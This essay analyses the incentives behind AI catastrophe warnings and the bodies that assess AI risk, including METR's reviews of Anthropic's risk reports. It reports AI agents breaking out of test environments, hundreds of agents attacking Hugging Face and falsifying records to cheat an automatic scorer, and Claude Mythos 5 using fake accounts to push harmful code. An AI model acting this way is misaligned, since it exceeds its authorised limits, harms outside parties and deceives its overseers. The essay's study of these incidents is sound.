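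Assessors therefore serve this audience better by reporting a probability or a range than by giving a verdict, provided they disclose the choices that could change that estimate. Rudner is right that assessors who must give a verdict can't avoid a value judgement.

### What the assessor stands to lose

None of these philosophers would let assessors set the standard of proof by what an error would do to their own careers. Rudner was concerned with how serious a mistake would be "in the typically ethical sense", and Shrader-Frechette is concerned with the public's vulnerability. Jeffrey and MacGillivray don't think it is the assessor's job to weigh the consequences of an error. John and Betz want claims that people with different values can all rely on. If a scientist won't mention a danger until it is 91% likely because colleagues punish false alarms and overlook misses, none of these views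 justifies that threshold.

Asking such a scientist for a probability instead of a verdict would not completely solve the problem. Someone afraid of raising a false alarm could classify borderline slides as healthy and then honestly report the resulting low estimate of risk.

Lost credibility can count when it harms other people, as it does if the public ignores the assessor's next warning.

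## Have warnings about AI so far proved false?

In December 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". The charge is fair only if the advocates had predicted that those particular systems would end it. Most of the best-known warnings claimed something else:

| Warning | Claim | By when | Verdict |
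|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on its GPT-2 model, 2019 | People could use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations | No date | False for GPT-2, borne out for later models |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Developers can't reliably control their most powerful systems, and humanity might lose control | No date | First part borne out, second too vague to judge |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI poses a risk of human extinction | No date | Too vague to judge |
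| Dario Amodei on biological weapons, July 2023 | There is a substantial risk that AI will give many more people the ability to carry out large attacks | Two to three years | Still open |
| Researchers on AI agents, 2016 | Agents will more often reach their targets in ways nobody intended | No date | Borne out |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | The chance that AI kills everyone is above 10% | Ten years | Still open |

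### A delayed model and two open letters

GPT-2 was a program that continued whatever text a user typed in. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version and held back the full one because it feared misuse. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release, which was stronger than OpenAI's wording. The company released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

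The delay in releasing GPT-2 can't explain why so little went wrong, because two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy in August. The warning about GPT-2 itself was therefore a false alarm, but it did little harm, since other researchers waited at most nine months for the model. The general worry was sound, because people now use newer models to write spam, scams and propaganda. Since 2024 OpenAI has reported on covert influence campaigns that used its own models, although most of the campaigns reached few people.

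The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the pause letter in the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did, and they have since released many stronger models without a catastrophe. That doesn't refute the letter, because six months was the length of the proposed pause, not a forecast of when a disaster might come.

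The most alarming lines in the letter were questions, which can't turn out to be false. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI, quote one about whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The signatories also stated that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control the most powerful systems. That claim was about the situation when they wrote, and what happened at OpenAI in July 2026 supports it.

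The 22-word extinction statement came from another American group, the Center for AI Safety. Its signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported more than 350 signatories, including the Nobel-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called the statement a "coming out" for people who had voiced such concerns only in private. James Hansen described a similar reticence among glaciologists.

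It is easier to get hundreds of people to sign a statement that gives no probability or date. But nobody can later check whether such a statement was right, so nobody can use it to credit the signatories or clear them of raising a false alarm.

The closest thing to a failed prediction may be a 2023 proposal from The Future Society, a policy group. The group recommended strict controls on models trained with more than 10^23 calculations, arguing that they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already published a model above that threshold, and it caused no catastrophe. The group was proposing a rule against a possible danger, not predicting a catastrophe, but such a low threshold makes later warnings easier to dismiss.

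### Biological weapons

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the clearest dated warning. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that making a biological weapon requires some knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks or online, and that AI could already supply part of it. He saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all of it within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026, and no biological attack carried out with AI's help is publicly known.

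The absence of an attack doesn't show that Amodei's warning was false, because he was talking about what AI would make possible. Early experiments were reassuring. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that teams planning an imaginary attack did no better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. The same month OpenAI reported a test on 100 biologists and students in which those using its model did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

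A more realistic trial followed in the summer of 2025, when the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory work modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Those percentages represent four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The novices with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks.

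By the end of 2026 those models were well over a year old, and a weak result for them is little evidence about their successors. Anthropic and OpenAI both added stricter safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their newest models would help a novice. If the safeguards work, they will make the original warning look mistaken, just as repairs made the warnings about the Year 2000 problem look mistaken.

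### The break-in at Hugging Face

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and five other researchers discussed "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to earn a high score without doing the intended task. They expected this to become more common as AI agents and their surroundings grew more complex. Other writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid interference.

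METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Their written reasoning suggests that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could cheat to pass.

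OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test, and an impossible hacking task is far more likely to prompt cheating than ordinary office work. But nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and some joined the attack after noting that it was outside their task. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has also reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The warning that agents would go beyond their authorised limits has come true.

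The break-in is much weaker evidence for the warnings about extinction. In his summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the investigators checked, but apparently did so to fool the automatic scorer. Even so, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

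The inquiry's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at a single week, and relied heavily on AI to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Since OpenAI confirms the main facts, these limits make it more likely that the investigators missed something than that they exaggerated.

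Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May. These missed warnings were the best-documented error of the summer, although the public argument was about whether outsiders had raised false alarms.

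### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had over 150 million views two days later.

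Coxon's claim was about what his colleagues believed, and some of them backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called the account "broadly accurate". But Hubinger's ten-year period ends in 2036 and Coxon's decade ends around 2030, so Hubinger's figure doesn't directly support Coxon's date.

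Other people had said much the same to far smaller audiences. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier posts about resigning over safety. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg thinks the public was more willing to listen in September because it had turned against data centres. He also points out that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right.

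His critics objected mostly to what he left out. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and said that fear without evidence of specific negligence would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini agreed that the post lacked proof, but thought it might make speaking out easier for other researchers.

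Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before the company was due to go public. Greed is therefore an unlikely motive for his warning, though fame is still possible. He told CBS News that AI is safe for people to use today (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026), so the harmlessness of current chatbots is not fair evidence against his warning.

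### What the sceptics get right

Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that many made bold, poorly supported claims about futures that nobody can prove or disprove. Their search ended in September 2024, before the strongest evidence about agents appeared, but the criticism applies well to the extinction statement. The probabilities people offer are no better supported. An expert quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says these people are "just giving you their gut feeling."

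The estimates are also not all for the same outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hinton's 10 to 20% chance of extinction beside Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

Sceptics have reasons to think such estimates are too high. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting to argue that experts overestimate the dangers in their own fields, and that forecasts quickly become less accurate over longer periods. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), arguing that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable.

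But some of those mistakes were underestimates of how fast AI would progress. Hinton used to think that general AI was decades away, and he left Google in 2023 after deciding it might come much sooner. A poor record of prediction is a good reason to treat 10% as a rough figure that could easily be 1% or 30%, but not to treat it as zero.

Critics have alleged a commercial motive for almost as long as people have warned about AI. In 2023 Dylan Baker, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". A company can gain if investors believe its product is immensely powerful, or if fear leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* reports that when Altman suggested licences for AI developers, Emad Mostaque, a rival chief executive, called them "a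 kinda moat".

Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She acknowledges that AI shares fell during the warnings, which would make them poor marketing. Companies usually protect their sales by denying danger, as the makers of leaded petrol and asbestos did.

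If the executives would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger were real, those warnings would not be evidence of either danger or safety. The evidence would have to come from people with less to gain and from events like the break-in. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the executives may be acting in their own interest but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

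The complaint that warnings distract from present harms is the hardest to test. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography among the harms that deserve attention instead. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of doom helps technology companies attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The journal discussed the risks of doomsday warnings again in April 2026.

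That argument is hard to reconcile with Mostaque's, since one critic fears too little regulation and the other fears regulation that favours the leaders. After Coxon's post, politicians moved towards regulation. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British member of parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

There is little sign that talk of extinction pushed other complaints about AI aside. Lichtenberg reports that most Americans came to oppose new data centres in early 2026, and that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. Politicians have limited time, so these concerns probably compete for it to some extent. Hendrycks said in 2023 that ignoring present harms and attending only to them would be equally reckless. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*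 recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on present harms but also understand the larger threat.

### A 10% warning when nothing happens

If Hubinger's estimate is exactly right and the chance of extinction by 2036 is 10%, there is a 90% chance that people will reach 2036 alive and remember his warning as a false alarm. Critics will probably also be able to quote dozens of similar warnings from other researchers. Because all of these concern the same event, they would count as only one failed warning.

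One such failure shows very little. Suppose someone in 2026 thinks the true risk over ten years is equally likely to be 10%, as Hubinger says, or 0.1%, as a sceptic might say. The chance of survival is 90% if Hubinger is right and 99.9% if the sceptic is. After ten safe years, the probability that Hubinger was right falls only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%. If he had put the risk at 90%, it would fall to about 9%. Survival would therefore be strong evidence against the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but very weak evidence against the claim that the risk is 10%.

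The uneventful years since 2023 are even weaker evidence that the warnings were false. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of getting through the first three safely would be about 97%. Most people who give such estimates expect the danger to grow as models improve, which would make an uneventful start even more likely.

Extinction also differs from the other dangers in that nobody would be left to record a correct warning. People can only ever look back on extinction warnings that haven't come true, however good the judgement behind them, so the fact that none has come true is no evidence against the people who gave the warnings.

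By the usual formula, a 10% risk justifies a warning if a miss would be more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, as extinction easily would be. But the formula doesn't show that the 10% estimate is sound. The astronomers who warned about the asteroid 2024 YR4 could measure its path and correct their estimate within a month. AI researchers have nothing comparable to measure, and the risk from AI depends partly on what companies and governments do next.

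A well-judged warning about AI therefore needs to include smaller claims that people can check along the way. Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, has made such a claim. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had got wrong before the inquiry, including the number of agents involved and how much they communicated. She now thinks that by about the end of February 2027 the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. If careful tests then show that they can't, she should lower her estimate of the larger danger. The tests would be essential because, without them, people couldn't distinguish an undetected operation from the absence of one.

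## What incentives face the bodies that assess AI catastrophe?

Two large groups of experts now assess AI for governments, much as the IPCC assesses climate change. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The report's first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The other group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), has 40 members. The UN General Assembly created it in 2025, and it published a preliminary report in July 2026.

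Both are too new to have a track record like the IPCC's, so for now the best way to predict how they might err is to look at how a false alarm or a missed warning would harm them.

### The evidence dilemma

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) aims to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may adopt "ineffective or even harmful interventions", while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

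The first edition warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". Only an unnecessary measure responds to a false alarm, since an ineffective one may be aimed at a real danger. The second edition's wording therefore leaves out the possibility that the danger doesn't exist, although the edition discusses experts who doubt some of the dangers.

The UN panel's version is more one-sided. The panel writes that governments need evidence, "but by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". It adds that governments acting now would have "insufficient scientific grounding", but doesn't describe what harm that might cause.

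The two accounts are not independent. The UN panel cites the second edition of the Safety Report when it explains the dilemma. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report.

Putting numbers on the dilemma turns it into an ordinary decision. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real. Acting now means a loss of 1 unit, but would prevent a loss of 100 units if the danger is real. Waiting two years would settle the question, but by then it might be too late to act. If the chance of being too late is 10%, the average loss from waiting is 0.05 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1), or about 0.5 units, so waiting is better. If that chance is 30%, the average loss is about 1.5 units, so acting now is better. The two choices are equally good when the chance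 is about 19%. Neither body gives a figure for this chance in its account of the dilemma.

### Loss of control without a number

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They write that current systems can't cause this. Some experts think it's implausible even in the future, while others think it's "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention because it would be so severe. Some experts take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome. Bengio and colleagues give no probability, and describe loss of control as "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

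The first edition divided the experts into those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who gave it a modest probability. The second edition no longer mentions the group that thought it likely. Without numbers, readers can't tell whether opinion shifted or the second edition merged two groups to save space.

The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. "Grows significantly" could mean a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, or from 5% to 10%. Losing control could also mean very different events, from a catastrophe to an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI arguably lost control of several hundred agents for a while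 and nobody died.

The panel gives seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include biological and chemical weapons but not loss of control.

Both bodies use forecasts elsewhere. The UN panel quotes a survey in which the median economist expected productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year by 2030, and the second edition of the Safety Report includes forecasts of AI capabilities. They have a fair reason to treat loss of control differently, because economists have decades of productivity figures and nobody has data on AI takeovers. But experts still hold very different opinions about loss of control, and the bodies could have reported that range.

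### What the authors stand to lose

Predictions with deadlines are the easiest to hold against a body that assesses AI catastrophe. The Safety Report has come out about once a year, and the UN panel plans to update its report throughout the year. If either body gave ten accidents a 20% chance each of happening within 12 months, and those figures were right, about eight of the accidents would not happen, and critics could quote those predictions as failures by the next edition.

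Statements about the present avoid this problem because nobody can call them failed predictions, but they can be out of date within months. The second edition of the Safety Report, which used evidence published before December 2025, states in a heading that long-term autonomous operation "is not yet feasible". It also reports that the length of task AI agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, that length would have doubled again by the time the UN panel reported in July.

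Reporting a disagreement is safer still. If experts disagree about loss of control in 2026, nothing that happens later can make a report of that disagreement false. Authors therefore have a clearer private interest in being vague than in staying silent. They can also have better motives for vague wording, since these bodies have to find language that people from dozens of countries will accept.

Both bodies also spread responsibility widely. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the Safety Report, which carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any one of them. The UN panel doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. This protects authors from blame for both missed warnings and false alarms. If 100 people share the blame equally for either error, each bears a hundredth of it, and the warning threshold doesn't change.

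The threshold for warning rises if blame for a miss is shared but blame for a false alarm is not. Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the Safety Report, so critics would probably blame him by name for a false alarm. If he lost 10 points of reputation for a false alarm and 0.1 for his share of the blame for a miss, his private threshold would be a probability of catastrophe of 10/10.1, or about 99%. But if people survived the catastrophe, they might well single out the chairman for blame over the miss too.

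If an author failed to warn of extinction and it happened, nobody would be left to blame him. An author who cared only about his reputation would therefore lose nothing by staying silent, and would never warn of extinction unless he was certain of it.

Extinction would kill the authors too, which gives them a personal reason to warn. Suppose an author values survival at 100,000 points and loses 10 points for a false alarm. If a warning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction when the danger is real, it is worth 10 points in that case, and the threshold for warning falls to 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the threshold is about 9%. Authors' willingness to warn may therefore depend on whether they think governments read their reports.

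### Pressures towards alarm

Some contributors to the Safety Report have already taken a public position on the danger. Bengio signed the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are senior advisers to the report, have also warned of extinction. A conclusion that the danger is small might embarrass them.

But the authors also include sceptics. Sayash Kapoor helped write the second edition, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. In 2025 they argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to unfold, so an alarming conclusion might embarrass them. With people on both sides, the most likely result is a sentence about how much experts disagree. Bengio has final responsibility, though, and he is on the worried side.

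Press attention could also encourage alarm. Newspapers reported far more bad news than good about climate science, and they may well treat AI the same way. A new body has a particular reason to want attention, because it must convince governments that its next report is worth paying for. If the UN panel found that AI posed no unusual danger, some governments might wonder why they needed a standing panel. So far there is little sign that these incentives have distorted the panel's work. Its preliminary report gives a lot of space to AI's benefits, and lists its warning of catastrophe among many other concerns, such as deepfakes and the mental health of chatbot users.

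A smaller accident can damage an assessor's reputation because it leaves people alive to blame the assessor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and also provides staff for the Safety Report, had such an accident in 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. The institute had allowed internet access as standard in such tests but has since stopped doing so.

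In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of the abilities needed for loss of control, in particular laboratory settings. That was a fair description of the models of 2025, but it looked complacent by August. Bengio and colleagues now have a self-interested reason to use stronger language in the next edition, but they also have a good scientific one, because the incidents are evidence about how AI agents behave. Stronger language therefore wouldn't show that they were protecting themselves.

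### A record that could settle the question

The same scale of points shows how much the private threshold depends on guesses:

| Warning | Loss for a false alarm | Loss for a miss | Private threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by a stated date | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| The same, with 8 points of credit for warning | 10 | 0 | 20% |
| A smaller accident by a stated date | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| A smaller accident, no date, one false alarm in ten noticed | 1 | 10 | 9% |

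Nobody has measured these losses, so it is unclear whether AI assessment bodies lean towards alarm or reassurance. Their existing reports can't be used to settle this, because statements without probabilities or dates can't be scored.

A record of dated probabilities for harmful events could show whether a body misjudges the danger. If events it rated at 10% happened 20% of the time, the body would be understating the danger, and if they happened 5% of the time, it would be overstating it. About 100 forecasts of 10% would be enough to distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 20%. On average, 10 events would happen in the first case and 20 in the second, and a dividing line at 15 would give the wrong answer less than one time in ten. That assumes the events are independent, which they wouldn't be if one unexpected advance in AI caused many of them at once.

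The forecasts would have to be about accidents and attacks, because test scores measure only what AI can do. The UN panel notes that AI reached gold-medal standard in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad "significantly earlier than many experts had predicted". Experts who underestimated AI's abilities could still have overestimated its dangers. Bengio and colleagues explain that loss of control also depends on whether AI systems tend to use their abilities harmfully and on what access people give them.

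Forecasts of smaller events can't directly test an estimate of extinction. If a body publishes such an estimate, however, researchers could ask its report's authors in confidence for their own and compare them with the published figure. If the private estimates were usually higher, that would be evidence of reticence, like Jonathan Shanklin's remark that climate scientists' best guesses were worse than the IPCC's figures. If they were usually lower, that would suggest the body was exaggerating.

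### METR's review of Anthropic

Smaller assessors sometimes commit to a judgement about particular models. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of its own models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but listed ways it could be wrong, such as underestimating how often models realise that someone is testing them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

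In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

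A reviewer can, without contradiction, accept a conclusion and doubt the methods behind it. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the methods would detect a high risk 95% of the time, a reassuring result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If they would detect it only half the time, the chance falls only to 5.3%, and the reviewer has to rely on other evidence. For METR, that evidence was the models' limited abilities, and it will get weaker as the models improve.

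A risk that everyone agrees is "low" can still justify a warning. Most people would call a 1 in 200 chance low, but it is five times the 1 in 1,000 threshold for warning about a catastrophe 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

METR's judgement is more useful than a statement that experts disagree, although a cynic could say, with some justification, that it protects METR against both errors. METR can point to its agreement that the risk was low if nothing happens, and to its doubts about the methods if there is a disaster. But METR identifies the evidence its judgement depends on, so readers know to stop relying on it once the models become more capable.

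METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### Developers and outside reviewers

Developers know the most about their own models and have the most to lose by raising an alarm. Suppose delaying a model costs a company $10 billion, and a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm. If the delay costs society the same $10 billion, society should delay the model when the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 0.01%. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own threshold is 10/(10 + 1,000), or about 1%. Even an honest company that cared only about its shareholders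 would therefore release models with up to 100 times the risk society should accept.

Other incentives push developers towards caution. A company's reassurance has a date and a known author, so survivors of an accident could easily hold the company responsible, as the Italian courts did with Bernardo De Bernardinis after the L'Aquila earthquake. Developers may also profit from a reputation for safety.

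Anthropic's record is mixed. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act in ways that contributed to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company later raised its estimate to "low", which a developer that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to do. But it also told Congress in a letter that several break-ins by its models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, a statement it later walked back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. Amodei replied to critics with a list of safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including a delay to its Mythos model.

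Outside reviewers don't lose sales when they raise an alarm, but they may lose access. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions. They had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and call their work "relatively lightweight". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published 16 days later, was based on much more access, but discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders can't judge which mattered more.

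Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. He was responding to Amodei's proposal in September that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

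These ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR also has a reason to find fault, since a reviewer that always agreed would soon stop looking independent. But the public can't see whether METR softened or dropped any criticism to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic and METR both revised their documents while working on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Such exchanges can correct mistakes, but they make it harder to know how much the two initially disagreed.

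METR's reviewers are also easier to blame than contributors to the international reports. Three people signed the October review, which concerns particular models at a particular time. If one of those models caused a disaster, survivors would know who had agreed that the risk was low. That gives the reviewers a stronger reason to avoid a missed warning than any one of 100 contributors has.

Preparing for an outside review can also reveal errors. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' hacking tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million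 records and found no other break-ins as serious.

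## How can an assessment body give both errors their due weight?

Assessors stay quiet too often if a false alarm would hurt them but nobody would notice a missed warning. A remedy can make a false alarm do less harm to assessors who had good reason to raise it, or it can make missed warnings easier to see. Few remedies do both, and most can fail in ways their designers didn't expect.

### Alert levels

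If a warning can only be on or off, any warning that isn't followed by a disaster looks like a false alarm, and everyone knows who issued it. Volcano observatories avoid this problem by reporting how restless a volcano is, which they can measure, instead of whether it will erupt. After its troubles at Mammoth Lakes, the US Geological Survey eventually adopted a single system for the whole country. Its four levels are Normal, Advisory (unrest above the usual background), Watch (escalating unrest, or an eruption that poses little hazard) and Warning (a hazardous eruption that is imminent, under way or suspected) (USGS, 2006). A colour code of green, yellow, orange and red serves the same purpose for pilots.

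Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018) reviewed the Alaskan record since 1989 in *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*. The observatory announced unrest 23 times with no eruption following, but they count only one false alarm. It was at Mount Spurr in late 1992, when the observatory raised its color code to red and said a large eruption was likely within 24 to 48 hours.

This good record depends partly on how false alarms are defined. Monitored volcanoes first went from green to yellow 31 times. An eruption had already started in eight of those cases, one followed in six, and none was confirmed in 17. If the eight eruptions already under way are left out, a yes-or-no system would count 17 of the remaining 23 notices (74%) as false alarms, the same share as for American tornado warnings. Alaska is also an easy place to try graded alerts, because most of its volcanoes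 are remote and a notice seldom requires anyone to leave home.

Alert levels don't prevent misses. The observatory gave notice before 7 of 21 eruptions at volcanoes with a working network of seismometers, but before only 2 of 32 at volcanoes without one. A low level can also give people false reassurance. Japan's Mount Ontake erupted at 11:52 on 27 September 2014, when many hikers were near the summit. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, the alert was at Level 1, labelled "Normal", and the meteorological agency raised it to Level 3 only at 12:36. The eruption left 63 people dead or missing. The agency has since replaced the word "Normal" with a reminder that the volcano is active.

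The colour scale for terrorism that the US government introduced in 2002 had the opposite fault. Security Magazine reports that officials adjusted it 16 times but never took it below yellow, the middle of its five levels. Fran Townsend, who co-chaired a review of the scale, explains in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) that the level went up but there wasn't necessarily a system for bringing it down. Fear of blame is a likely reason, since an official who lowers the level a week before an attack has reassured the public on a known date, much as Bernardo De Bernardinis did at L'Aquila.

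The reviewers suggested that the colour-coded terrorism alert level should drop automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up, according to Security Debrief. The system that replaced the colour codes in 2011 gives every alert an expiry date, as Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains. When an alert expires automatically, no official has to take responsibility for lowering it.

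### Probabilities, and a separate place for the worst case

Stating a probability lets people distinguish a sound warning that didn't come true from a careless one. The asteroid network gave 2024 YR4 an almost 99% chance of missing the Earth, so nobody could fairly complain when it turned out to be on course to miss. It also helped that the notice had placed no burden on the public. In the road-salt experiment, adding a probability improved people's decisions and probably their trust. But people may ignore a low probability when they should act on it. Experts also sometimes can't agree on a figure, which may be why neither of the international AI reports gives one for loss of control.

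Experts who can't agree about an outcome tend to leave it out. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) points out that the IPCC's first three assessments omitted rapid ice loss from their tables of sea-level projections. The IPCC treated rapid ice loss as improbable, although nobody knew how probable it was.

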